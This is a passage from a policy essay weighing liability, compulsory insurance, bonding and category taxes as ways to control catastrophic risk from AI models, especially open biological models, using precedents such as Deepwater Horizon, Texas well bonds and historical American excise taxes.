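Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect this for frontier AI. Weil also suggests that open release may need direct regulation. If a terrorist group built a biological weapon with a modified open model, its developer could plausibly be liable. But if the release helped rival companies catch up and pushed everyone to take more risks, no court would hold the developer responsible for what followed.

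Another difficulty is that precautions against small accidents may do little to prevent a catastrophe. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can have ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. In this model, making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop it from giving the product too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if the company then does less safety research. When research reduces the product's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead the company to choose the best levels of both autonomy and research.

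When research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule achieves this. Chen and Hua add, in the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, that regulation limiting the extreme risk can then perform better. Liability probably falls short because higher damages for ordinary accidents reward a company only for preventing those accidents. For example, removing viral sequences from a protein model's training data does nothing to prevent ordinary errors in enzyme design, so higher damages for those errors wouldn't encourage a company to do it.

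Liability is easier to apply to self-driving vehicles than in biology, because the vehicles have frequent accidents and identifiable makers. If regulation can still reduce the extreme risk of such products better than liability can, the case for regulation should be at least as strong for a model that causes no ordinary accidents. A tax on the extreme risk might also work if officials could measure that risk.

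### Two-tier liability

The best defense of taxes comes from the oil industry. In April 2010, an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. BP created a $20 billion fund for the damage, although American law capped its liability at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken certain rules. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, point out that a spill of this size would have bankrupted almost any other company.

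They propose removing the cap and dividing the cost of a disaster into two tiers. In the first, the company is strictly liable for all the damage it can afford to pay for. In the second, it pays an annual tax equal to the expected damage beyond that amount:

annual tax = chance that losses exceed the company's means × (average loss in that case − the company's means)

Suppose a well has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing losses above $20 billion, and the average loss in that case is $50 billion. An operator with $20 billion owes a tax of (1/1,000) × ($50 billion − $20 billion), or $30 million a year. It also pays an average of $20 million a year in liability for such disasters. Together, the tax and liability equal the full expected harm of $50 million a year.

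| | Deepwater well, per year | Hypothetical biological model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Average loss | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| Developer's or operator's means | $20 billion | $10 million |
| Expected payment through liability | $20 million | $10 |
| Tax | $30 million | $999,990 |

For the biological model, the second tier, the tax, provides nearly all of the deterrence, because the laboratory can pay for so little of the damage. The tax doesn't depend on a near miss, a successful lawsuit or a rich defendant, so it avoids the problems that make Weil's proposal fail in this case. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model with limited liability, a tax on expected harm also did better than a tax on actual harm, for much the same reason.

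But the scheme then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well, so the tax is as uncertain as the simple corrective tax, which varied a thousandfold across the hypothetical range of expert estimates. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call their figures "purely illustrative" and want considerable work on the distribution of losses before any scheme begins. That work can start from a record of past accidents for oil spills, but there is no comparable record for biological models.

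The scheme also restricts who may drill. Viscusi and Zeckhauser worry that under unlimited liability, companies with little to lose would enter the industry and take excessive risks. They would therefore admit only operators with proven financial resources, including insurance, and suggest requiring $20 billion for deepwater drilling in the Gulf. For other activities, they suggest requiring the highest damages so far, or an amount that losses have only a 1% chance of exceeding over the next decade.

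Neither guideline works for biological models. One bases the required amount on the highest damages so far, which are zero. To apply the other, suppose laboratories release 1,000 models over the decade. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 0.1 per cent, so the required amount is again zero. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the total is about 10 per cent and the required amount is $1 trillion, which no developer has. This guideline would therefore admit every developer or none, depending on which expert's estimate is right.

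An annual tax also suits a well better than a model. An operator can plug a well and stop paying, but a laboratory can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. If the one-in-a-million chance recurred every year, the laboratory would owe about $1 million a year indefinitely, even after it closed. The government would have to collect the whole sum before release, about $25 million at an interest rate of 4 per cent.

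Viscusi and Zeckhauser meant the tax to work alongside other controls. They call for a moratorium on new deepwater drilling until Congress adopts their plan, with an exemption for companies that accept strict liability, show they have the financial resources, pay the tax and undergo a safety review. Their plan, probably the best-developed case for taxing catastrophic risk, includes something very close to a licence.

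### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance and let insurers set the price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains how this could help with judgment-proof firms. A premium that reflects a firm's risk spreads the expected cost of a disaster over the years before it happens, and it gives the firm a reason to be careful because careful firms pay less. The insurance has to be compulsory, since a firm has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay.

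Insurance can also create moral hazard, meaning that firms take less care because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer might inspect the firm, require safety practices, make the firm bear part of each loss, or refuse coverage. Trout expects such efforts to be most useful for rare, catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers' complaints and ordinary competition do little to prevent those.

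Trout limits the argument to accidents, excluding deliberate attacks and misuse, because nobody can insure against the consequences of their own attack. An insurer might agree to cover a developer whose model someone else misuses, since the developer didn't intend the harm, but the insurer would have to predict the attackers' behaviour as well as the developer's.

The size of the policy matters too. Suppose an insurer covers the laboratory for $1 billion. At a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the expected claim is $1,000, so the premium would be about that plus the insurer's costs and profit. The policy raises the sum available to victims a hundredfold, but the laboratory still pays only about a thousandth of the expected harm. For the premium to reflect the full $1 million of expected harm, the insurer would have to be able to pay out $1 trillion.

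Insurance also depends on the liability rules behind it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, criticise the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their activities. A liability insurer pays what its client legally owes, so a developer that nobody can successfully sue needs little cover, and its premium gives it little reason to take care.

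Trout recommends a narrow requirement that leads a few major AI developers to form or use a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The developers could then share safety research that each might otherwise neglect. Such insurance seems much harder to arrange for the hundreds of university groups that release biological models, because they have little money for premiums and an insurer would learn little from covering each one.

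Weil also supports compulsory insurance, describing it as a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. The required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to self-insure would not be allowed to deploy the model, so the insurer would in effect decide whether to license a poor laboratory.

### Small firms in hazardous trades

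The judgment-proof problem could be less serious in practice than in theory. Trout describes one reason, which comes from the economist Randolph Beard. A firm near bankruptcy may spend freely on prevention because it would otherwise lose the same money to its victims. This effect matters less as disasters become rarer, so it does little to reduce the problem for catastrophic AI risk.

Evidence from older industries suggests that the problem is real. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied risks such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a company time to avoid paying, for example by moving dangerous tasks into small, separate firms with few assets for victims to claim. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when changes to liability rules made lawsuits a greater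 threat. In a later book chapter, they link those changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern. Where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, companies were more likely to leave some stages of production to others, and small firms accounted for more of the production. Both results are what one would expect if companies were trying to keep their assets out of victims' reach, but neither study could observe every company's motives, and small firms enter an industry for many reasons.

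*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states whose own hazardous-waste laws made polluters strictly liable with states whose laws did not. It reports that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from lawsuits, but their number did not necessarily grow.

Liability can therefore reduce harm in a hazardous industry even if some firms escape it. But toxic releases are far more common than pandemics, and courts can trace many of them to a particular site. Much of the work on biological models also already takes place in small groups with few assets, an arrangement that large chemical companies had to create deliberately. If a liability law threatened larger developers, they could leave risky model releases to those groups.

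### An insurance requirement for Texas oil producers

The most detailed evidence comes from Texas, where oil and gas producers must plug their wells when production ends to prevent leaks. A producer that goes bankrupt before plugging a well leaves the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to provide a financial guarantee, such as a bond, under which another company promises to pay if the producer doesn't. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this change to measure how the chance to escape liability through bankruptcy affects producers' behaviour.

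The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, assigns the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when they had to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond in a given month with those that didn't yet need one. Most of the producers were small businesses, and 60 per cent had annual revenue below about $251,000 in 2010 dollars.

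The table shows the share of producers that left the industry each year (March to February), as reported in the online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
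| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Smaller producers were more likely to leave when the rule took effect. Among the smallest 80 per cent, production also fell by about 5 per cent once they had to have a bond. Licence renewals in the years just before and after the rule took effect had no measurable effect on production, so renewal itself probably did not cause the fall.

Environmental damage also fell. Producers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by almost a quarter, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. When Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison, the estimated drop in blowouts was smaller, at 51 per cent, and the estimated effect on exits was slightly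 larger.

Texas lost little of its most valuable production. Among the smallest 60 per cent of producers, 12.8 per cent of high-quality leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 3.9 per cent in adjacent years. Much of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Most of the production that disappeared was expensive and may have done more harm than good.

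According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on a producer's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. The small producers with the worst records left the industry, while large producers' violations hardly changed. The bond requirement thus acted as a price for producers that could get a bond and as a ban for those that couldn't. A flat tax would also have driven out some small producers, but it would have charged careful and careless producers the same rate.

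The bonding rule made producers more careful, but the bonds were too small to make them pay for all the cleanup. Under the *Texas Statutes*, a producer with ten or fewer onshore wells can cover them all with a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more needs $250,000. A typical well costs between $20,000 and $180,000 to plug, so plugging ten wells would cost between 8 and 72 times the smaller bond. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015. Texas listed about 6,000 abandoned wells in 2021. *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the backlog of orphan wells had reached a record of more than 11,000 by April 2026.

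Larger companies can also sell their old wells to smaller ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, studied such sales in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. Some sales are useful because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. But a summary of the study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had not. The difference was especially large for wells sold to small companies.

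A large company with a hazardous biological model could do something similar by transferring it to a start-up before release. A law could prevent this by holding the original company liable as well. To prevent it with a tax, the government would have to collect the money before the transfer or base the tax on the model, so that the bill stays the same whoever owns the model.

The Texas evidence is encouraging for any rule that makes firms pay or prove something in advance, including a tax. But insurers in Texas could judge thousands of producers by their past accidents, and the state knows where the wells are. An insurer asked to cover a new biological model has no past pandemics of this kind to study and can't inspect copies of the model after its release. It could still refuse to cover models trained on listed pathogen data, or charge more for them, but it would be using the same rough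 categories as a licensing or tax office.

### A model bill built around compute

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published model bills for American states. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. A catastrophe could be 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

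Parts of the bill would suit open biological models well. A developer that releases a model's parameters would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that anyone causes with the model, or with one derived from it, within five years. Each developer in the chain would be liable for the whole harm and could recover a share from the others.

But the bill applies only to a developer that has done a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. The model must also work in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and reasoning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task, and it exempts accredited universities. It would therefore not cover a university group that released a small model for predicting viral mutations, for several reasons.

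A company with a qualifying training run could also be liable for a smaller model, but only if that model met the two-domain test. The bill would also cover general-purpose models that can design proteins. It probably wouldn't make a frontier developer liable for a small biological model that a customer built from public papers using a coding agent, because the customer's model is not a modified version of the developer's.

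The companion bill comes closer to covering low-compute models. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier models as products, making developers liable for their defects. It covers developers that have exceeded 10^26 FLOP or that control a frontier model, which it defines without reference to compute. A frontier model must work in at least two cognitive domains and be capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption if it operated without meaningful human control. This bill has no exemption for universities.

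Whether a biological model would qualify is unclear. ESM3 performs more than one task, but a court might decide that its tasks all belong to one domain. The court might also decide that a protein model can't kill anyone by operating without human control, since a person must still make what it designs. A model that only predicts viral mutations would almost certainly not qualify.

Both bills put the 10^26 figure in square brackets, so legislators can easily change it. A state that wanted to cover low-compute models could replace it with a test based on pathogen data, and remove the two-domain requirement and the university exemption. A small laboratory would then be liable for the full cost of a disaster but could still pay only $10 million.

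## When a tax on a category of model is regulation

A category tax, whose rate depends on the kind of model, would charge developers before release, so it wouldn't require anyone to win a lawsuit. But some category taxes are effectively bans, because they single out one kind of model and set a rate that almost nobody can pay. Whether a tax is effectively a ban affects how well it works and, in the United States, whether it is lawful.

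### A tax that nobody pays

In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a cap on the size of a trial, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the algorithm, works better than any tax with a single rate per user. In an appendix, they show that a tax without this restriction can match the cap exactly. Under that tax, the company owes nothing if it serves the number of users that the regulator considers best, and all of its revenue if it serves any other number.

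During the trial, the tax has to take even more than that. A larger trial is more likely to reveal whether the algorithm is safe enough to sell later, so the company gains from it even if it keeps none of the money. The tax therefore includes a charge for the information. If the trial period and the later period count equally, a company that departs from the approved size owes:

tax = revenue from the trial + (chance that the trial is informative × revenue from a later full release)

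In the earlier example, a million people would each pay $10 per period, the best trial had 125,000 users, and a trial with 500,000 users was certain to be informative. A company that ran the larger trial would earn $5 million from it and owe $15 million in tax. If the tax took only the $5 million, the optimistic company would still prefer the larger trial. It is 90 per cent sure that the algorithm is harmless, so it would expect to make $9 million from later sales, while the approved trial would bring in an expected $5.75 million in total. Under the full tax, it would expect to lose $1 million by running the larger trial.

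No company would choose to pay this tax, so it would raise no money. Officials would also need to know the best trial size to write the tax, and they could just as easily put that number in a licence. Even the ordinary tax in the model becomes a yes-or-no decision in the second period, when the best rate is zero if the algorithm's expected benefits exceed its harm and the full price of the product if they don't.

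A category tax works like a licence only if it jumps from zero to a prohibitive rate at a point officials choose. At a more moderate rate, some developers will pay the tax and others will change what they build, which would not happen under an approval rule.

### Margarine, matches and child labour

The US Constitution gives Congress a limited list of powers. Until the late 1930s, the Supreme Court narrowly interpreted one of the most important, the power to regulate commerce between the states. Congress therefore sometimes taxed things it wanted to stop but doubted it could forbid.

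Margarine was an early target, largely because dairy farmers disliked the competition. In 1902 Congress set a tax of 10 cents a pound on margarine coloured to look like butter, and a quarter of a cent on white margarine. The government sought a $50 penalty from Leo McCray, an Ohio retailer who had bought coloured margarine stamped at the lower rate. McCray argued that Congress was using the tax to destroy a lawful business. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *McCray v. United States* (1904), reasoning that judges should not strike down a tax because of Congress's motives or because the rate was too high.

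Americans' yearly margarine consumption fell from about 120 million pounds to about 48 million. But manufacturers began to sell white margarine with a capsule of yellow dye, which customers mixed in at home. A laboratory could similarly avoid the higher tax rate on pathogen-trained models by training a model without viral data and leaving its users to add the data. Other scientists added viral data to Evo within weeks of its release.

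The tax on matches was closer to a ban. Many match factories used white phosphorus, whose fumes destroyed workers' jawbones. In 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, more than manufacturers charged for them, and banned their import and export. Manufacturers stopped making them, and the tax raised almost nothing. It was in effect a regulation, and it succeeded in ending the disease. The cost was low because a safer compound existed and the Diamond Match Company had given up its patent on it in 1911.

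The Supreme Court was less tolerant of a tax on child labour. After the Court struck down a law against shipping child-made goods across state lines, Congress passed a tax in 1919 on employers who broke certain rules. A factory could not employ children under 14, for example, or let those under 16 work more than eight hours a day. Breaking any of the rules meant owing 10 per cent of the whole year's profits. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina paid $6,312.79 for employing a boy under 14 and sued to get the money back.

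The company won in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). The Court considered the charge a penalty, partly because an employer owed the same share of its profits for one child on one day as for 500 children all year. Employers who didn't know a child was too young owed nothing, although knowledge normally matters for punishment and not for taxes. The Department of Labor could inspect factories, as well as the tax authorities. Congress did not ban most factory work by children until 1938, after the Court had begun to take a broader view of the commerce power.

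### Firearms and health insurance

The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a few other weapons at $200 per transfer. Dealers also paid a tax of $200 a year. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld the tax on dealers, although only 27 had paid it in 1934 and 22 in 1935. The Court noted that every tax discourages something, and that this one raised at least some revenue. It also accepted the law's registration rules as a way to help collect the tax.

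The Court returned to the question in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about a payment Congress required from people without health insurance. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the payment with the child labour tax, and the Court upheld it as a tax by five votes to four. For most people, the payment was much less than the price of insurance. Someone earning $35,000 a year would owe about $60 a month, while a policy would cost about $400 a month. People owed the payment whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule. The tax office collected it in the ordinary way but could not prosecute people who refused to pay. The government expected it to raise about $4 billion a year.

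Roberts also stressed that going without insurance had no legal consequence beyond the tax, so anyone who paid it had complied with the law. Under this test, a tax can push people towards one choice but must leave them able to make the other. The confiscatory tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' appendix would probably fail, because it takes everything from anyone who departs from the plan and is designed to raise nothing. A tax becomes harder to defend as a tax the more closely it copies an approval rule.

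### A firearms tax cut to zero

Congress never raised the $200 charge on firearms transfers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, puts its original value at roughly $5,000 in today's money, so by 2025 inflation had cut the charge's real value by about 96 per cent. The approval process had become the more serious obstacle. A buyer had to send fingerprints, a photograph and a detailed description of the weapon to ATF, the federal firearms agency, send a copy of the application to local police, and wait for permission. Breaking the rules could lead to ten years in prison.

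In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and the law's miscellaneous category of "any other weapons", effective January 2026. It kept the $200 tax on machine guns and destructive devices. Congress also left the application forms, registry and criminal penalties in place for the weapons it no longer taxed, as the Washington Examiner's *Congress zeroed out the gun tax* points out.

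On 5 August 2026 the Texas court ruled that Congress could not use its taxing power to require registration of these weapons, because the rules no longer helped to raise any money. The government had argued that registration still supported a separate yearly tax of $500 or $1,000 on firearms businesses, but the court rejected this because that tax has its own registration system. The court also refused to uphold the rules under the commerce power, because Congress had relied only on the taxing power when it wrote them.

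The last point is open to dispute, since the Supreme Court has said that a law's validity doesn't depend on which power Congress names. But the result fits other recent decisions in the same region. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that the requirement to buy health insurance could not survive as a tax once Congress had cut the payment to zero. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and did not decide the tax question. In April 2026 the same appeals court ruled in a case on home distilling. According to AmmoLand's *Fifth Circuit Home Distillery Opinion Could Strengthen NFA Challenges* (2026), it held that Congress cannot use a tax as a cover for simple prohibition.

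The firearms ruling protects only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) notes that it does not apply nationwide. The Justice Department missed the deadline to request a delay while it considered an appeal, according to Lickenbrock's *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (2026), published by the gun-control group Everytown. A group of lawmakers urged the department not to appeal, arguing in a letter published by Senator Daines's office (2026) that a tax of zero cannot support the rules created to collect it.

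By early October the department had decided against an appeal (Krebs, 2026, *Not Seeking 'Revenge,' DOJ Lets Current Over the Counter Suppressor Sales*). On 9 October ATF stopped enforcing many of the registration and approval rules nationwide (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers*). Within 15 months, a change to a tax rate in a budget law had led to the end of a registration system more than 90 years old. No appeals court has ruled on the firearms question, and a later administration could resume enforcement against people the ruling doesn't protect.

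A law requiring developers to register pathogen-trained models so that they can be taxed would be open to the same attack if a later Congress cut the tax rate. Legislators could reduce this risk by also relying explicitly on the commerce power, which would probably cover models that developers distribute across state lines. But Congress could use that power to require a licence directly, so it would not need to present the requirement as a tax.

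### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

One American category tax worked as a real price. In 1989 Congress taxed chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and as solvents. Each chemical had an ozone-depletion factor, which compared the damage done by a pound of it with the damage done by a pound of CFC-11. The tax was:

tax = base rate × pounds × ozone-depletion factor

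The base rate was $1.37 in 1990. Congress later raised it to $5.35 for 1995, and by another 45 cents for each year after that. The table shows how much the factor mattered.

| Chemical | Common use | Ozone-depletion factor | Tax per pound in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | Solvent | 0.1 | $0.54 |
| CFC-113 | Solvent for electronics | 0.8 | $4.28 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigerant | 1 | $5.35 |
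| Halon-1301 | Fire extinguishers | 10 | $53.50 |

A pound of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it, and scientists could estimate that damage from laboratory measurements and models of the atmosphere. Companies also had many ways to reduce their tax bills. An electronics factory could clean its circuit boards with less solvent or a different one, and a repair shop could use recycled refrigerant, which was exempt. Each small improvement lowered the tax a company owed, whereas the child labour tax was the same for a single breach as for hundreds.

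Alongside the tax, the government limited production under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. It gave manufacturers tradable allowances and ended nearly all new production of halons after 1993 and of CFCs after 1995. No one could exceed those limits by paying the tax. The limits made the chemicals scarce and more expensive, which would have given manufacturers a windfall, and the tax moved part of it to the Treasury. Because both policies were in force at once, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in production the tax caused. The case therefore supports using a tax alongside a limit, but gives little evidence that the tax would have been enough by itself.

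### Harm per unit, room to adjust and permission

These cases raise three questions about a category tax. Can officials measure the harm that each taxed unit does? Can the payer reduce the bill by changing how it carries out the activity, without giving it up? And does paying the tax give the payer permission to go ahead?

| Tax | Did officials measure harm per unit? | Could the payer adjust? | Did payment buy permission? |
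|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured margarine | No | Yes, by leaving out the dye | Yes |
| White phosphorus matches | No | Yes, by using a safer compound | Only for sale within the country |
| Child labour | No | Only by following every rule | Yes, though the Court called the charge a penalty |
| Firearms transfers | No | No | No, buyers also needed approval |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes, in many ways | Only within production limits |

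If officials can't measure the harm, a tax may still change behaviour, but they can't know whether the rate is too high. If the payer can't adjust the activity, the tax can only stop it or collect money from it. If paying the tax doesn't buy permission, another rule determines who may go ahead, and the tax is a fee attached to that rule.

Faivre and Cen write that a corrective tax can change behaviour at the margin only if the payer can still reduce the tax base. A tax on a biological model therefore has to apply before release, when the developer can still choose different data or keep the model on its own computers.

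### An invented schedule for AI models

Suppose a government adopted a tax whose highest rate is the corrective tax for a model with a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster.

| Category | Rate | Example | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | $1 per 10^18 FLOP | Frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| Protein design, without listed pathogen data | $500 per release | Enzyme model from a university | $500 |
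| Trained on listed pathogen data | $10 million per release | Model that predicts viral mutations | $10 million |

The charge on general-purpose models is a real price. A frontier developer saves $1 million for every 1 per cent it cuts from its training compute, and once it has paid, it is allowed to release the model. The price may be wrong, because officials can measure the FLOP but not the harm that each FLOP does.

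The charge on protein-design models would add 5 per cent to the cost of training a model like RoseTTAFold, which is too little to have much effect on what laboratories build. Its main use would be to create a record of who is releasing what, which governments currently lack. After the firearms ruling, Congress would be safer requiring that record directly, so that the record didn't depend on the $500 charge.

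The charge on pathogen-trained models would affect laboratories differently. A group that designs enzymes may have included viral proteins only because they were in a public database. It could leave them out and save $9,999,500. If its model resembles ESM3, whose filtered version did almost as well as the unfiltered one on proteins from other organisms, the group would lose very little. The tax would then work like the one on matches, by moving the group from a hazardous ingredient to a cheap substitute.

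A vaccine laboratory has no such substitute, because the viral data are the reason for building the model. For a university group that earns nothing from the model, the tax is effectively a ban. A large drug company could pay the $10 million and post an equally dangerous model online, so whether the tax stopped a laboratory would depend on its wealth.

A government could try to copy the ozone tax by charging for each listed measurement in the training data, with higher rates for more hazardous kinds. Suppose the charge is $1 per measurement for ordinary viral data and $100 for data on how a virus evades immunity. A model trained on 50,000 measurements of each kind would owe $5.05 million, and its developer could save $5 million by leaving out the immune-evasion data. Developers would have more room to adjust than under a flat $10 million charge, and a laboratory that used a single listed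 sequence would not face a sudden jump in its bill.

But the factors would be guesses. Experiments that trained models with and without particular datasets could improve them, as atmospheric research did for ozone. The harm from data may also not add up the way ozone depletion does. Training on the first 10,000 measurements might add nothing useful to a model, while training on the next 10,000 might give it a dangerous ability. Two laboratories that each used half of a dataset would pay the same in total as one that used all of it, even if only the complete dataset was dangerous.

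A more practical adjustment would set a lower rate for safer forms of release. If the tax were $10 million for a downloadable model and $100,000 for one available only through an API, most developers who could afford hosting would choose the API. Officials can easily check this choice, and it preserves much of the model's scientific value. The tax would act as a real price because developers could reduce both the bill and the danger without giving up the project. Some university groups would still need help paying for hosting.

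Faivre and Cen discuss another adjustment, an exemption for systems that do well on official tests of safety or other qualities. They warn that such exemptions are fragile, because firms may learn to pass the test without reducing the underlying risk. At a rate as high as $10 million, a tax with this exemption would also come close to the confiscatory tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. A university laboratory would owe nothing if it passed but couldn't pay the tax if it failed, so the agency running the test would in practice decide which university models to approve.

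The government must still decide whether paying the tax is enough to permit release. If it is, the government has agreed to let a developer make a hazardous model permanently public for $10 million. If the developer must also convince officials that the model is safe enough, the government has a licensing system with a very high fee.

An American court would probably find the pathogen charge the hardest of the three to uphold as a tax. The charge is a thousand times what RoseTTAFold cost to train, and because it is flat, it ignores how much listed data a developer used. If the law also applied only to developers who knew their data were on the list, and biosecurity inspectors checked, it would resemble the child labour tax quite closely.

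### What the fiscal form still adds

Even if a category tax functions as a regulation, legislators may have practical reasons to write it as a tax. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Senate can pass major tax and spending laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other laws need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress passed the ozone tax through reconciliation, but a licensing law for biological models might never get 60 votes.

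Reconciliation also makes a tax easier to remove, and Congress used it to cut the firearms tax to zero. But Senate rules exclude provisions from reconciliation if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. In 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, found that taking silencers out of the registration system would break them, so Congress changed only the tax rate. Rules on testing or secure storage for biological models would probably be excluded for the same reason. A tax set so high that nobody paid it might be excluded too, since it would raise no revenue.

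Faivre and Cen's second practical argument is that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and firms already know how to pay them. Tax authorities hold records on many AI companies and can compare new returns with older ones. A small firm might also find one more tax easier to handle than new technical rules that required specialist staff. This argument is fairly strong for a compute tax, because a company's spending on chips and cloud services appears in its accounts.

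The case for a tax is weaker when the tax is on pathogen data. A laboratory's accounts would not show whether it had trained a model on harmless enzymes or on viral proteins, especially if it had downloaded both for free. Tax officials would need biologists to inspect the training data, and those biologists could as well work for a licensing office. Existing tax rules may also fit universities badly. The firearms law, for example, exempts state governments from its taxes. A category tax with a similar exemption might not apply to the University of Washington, a state university where scientists developed RoseTTAFold.

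The best argument for using a tax is that it could fund oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to $10 million for the federal centre that tests AI models, and that the institute asked for $73 million for 2027. Congress decides this funding each year. Under the invented schedule, the tax on a single frontier training run would raise $100 million, more than the institute's 2027 request. Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent American tobacco regulation, which the industry pays for partly through fees.

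Nearly all of this money would come from general-purpose models. If laboratories released 300 protein-design models a year, the $500 charge would raise $150,000. The pathogen charge would raise less money the better it worked. A government could still use the revenue from frontier developers to pay for secure data systems, DNA screening or API hosting for universities, but Faivre and Cen note that legislators may spend it on something else unless the law reserves it for those purposes.

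Faivre and Cen also accept that political pressure could weaken an AI tax before it passed, since large AI companies can lobby for exemptions while the people the tax would protect are scattered and less organised. Companies could move their work to countries with lower taxes, or restructure it to stay below a threshold. For biological and other risks from large models, Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may be appropriate, though they admit these do not put a price on particular harms. Such a tax would collect nothing from a laboratory that gives its model away.

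Faivre and Cen's most important warning is that a firm may treat a tax as a fee for doing harm, and even as moral permission to continue. They also say that letting firms pay and carry on can be an advantage, because a ban is sometimes too strong. The problem worries them more when the harm is irreversible. For privacy violations and discrimination, they suggest that setting a price may be wrong in principle, because it implies that some amount of the harm is acceptable.

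They don't apply that principle to biological weapons, but the case for doing so seems at least as strong. A company that had paid $10 million to release a model trained on pathogen data could say, with some justification, that the government had considered the danger and accepted the payment. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the law that payment does not authorise release, but they would then have to specify who can authorise it.
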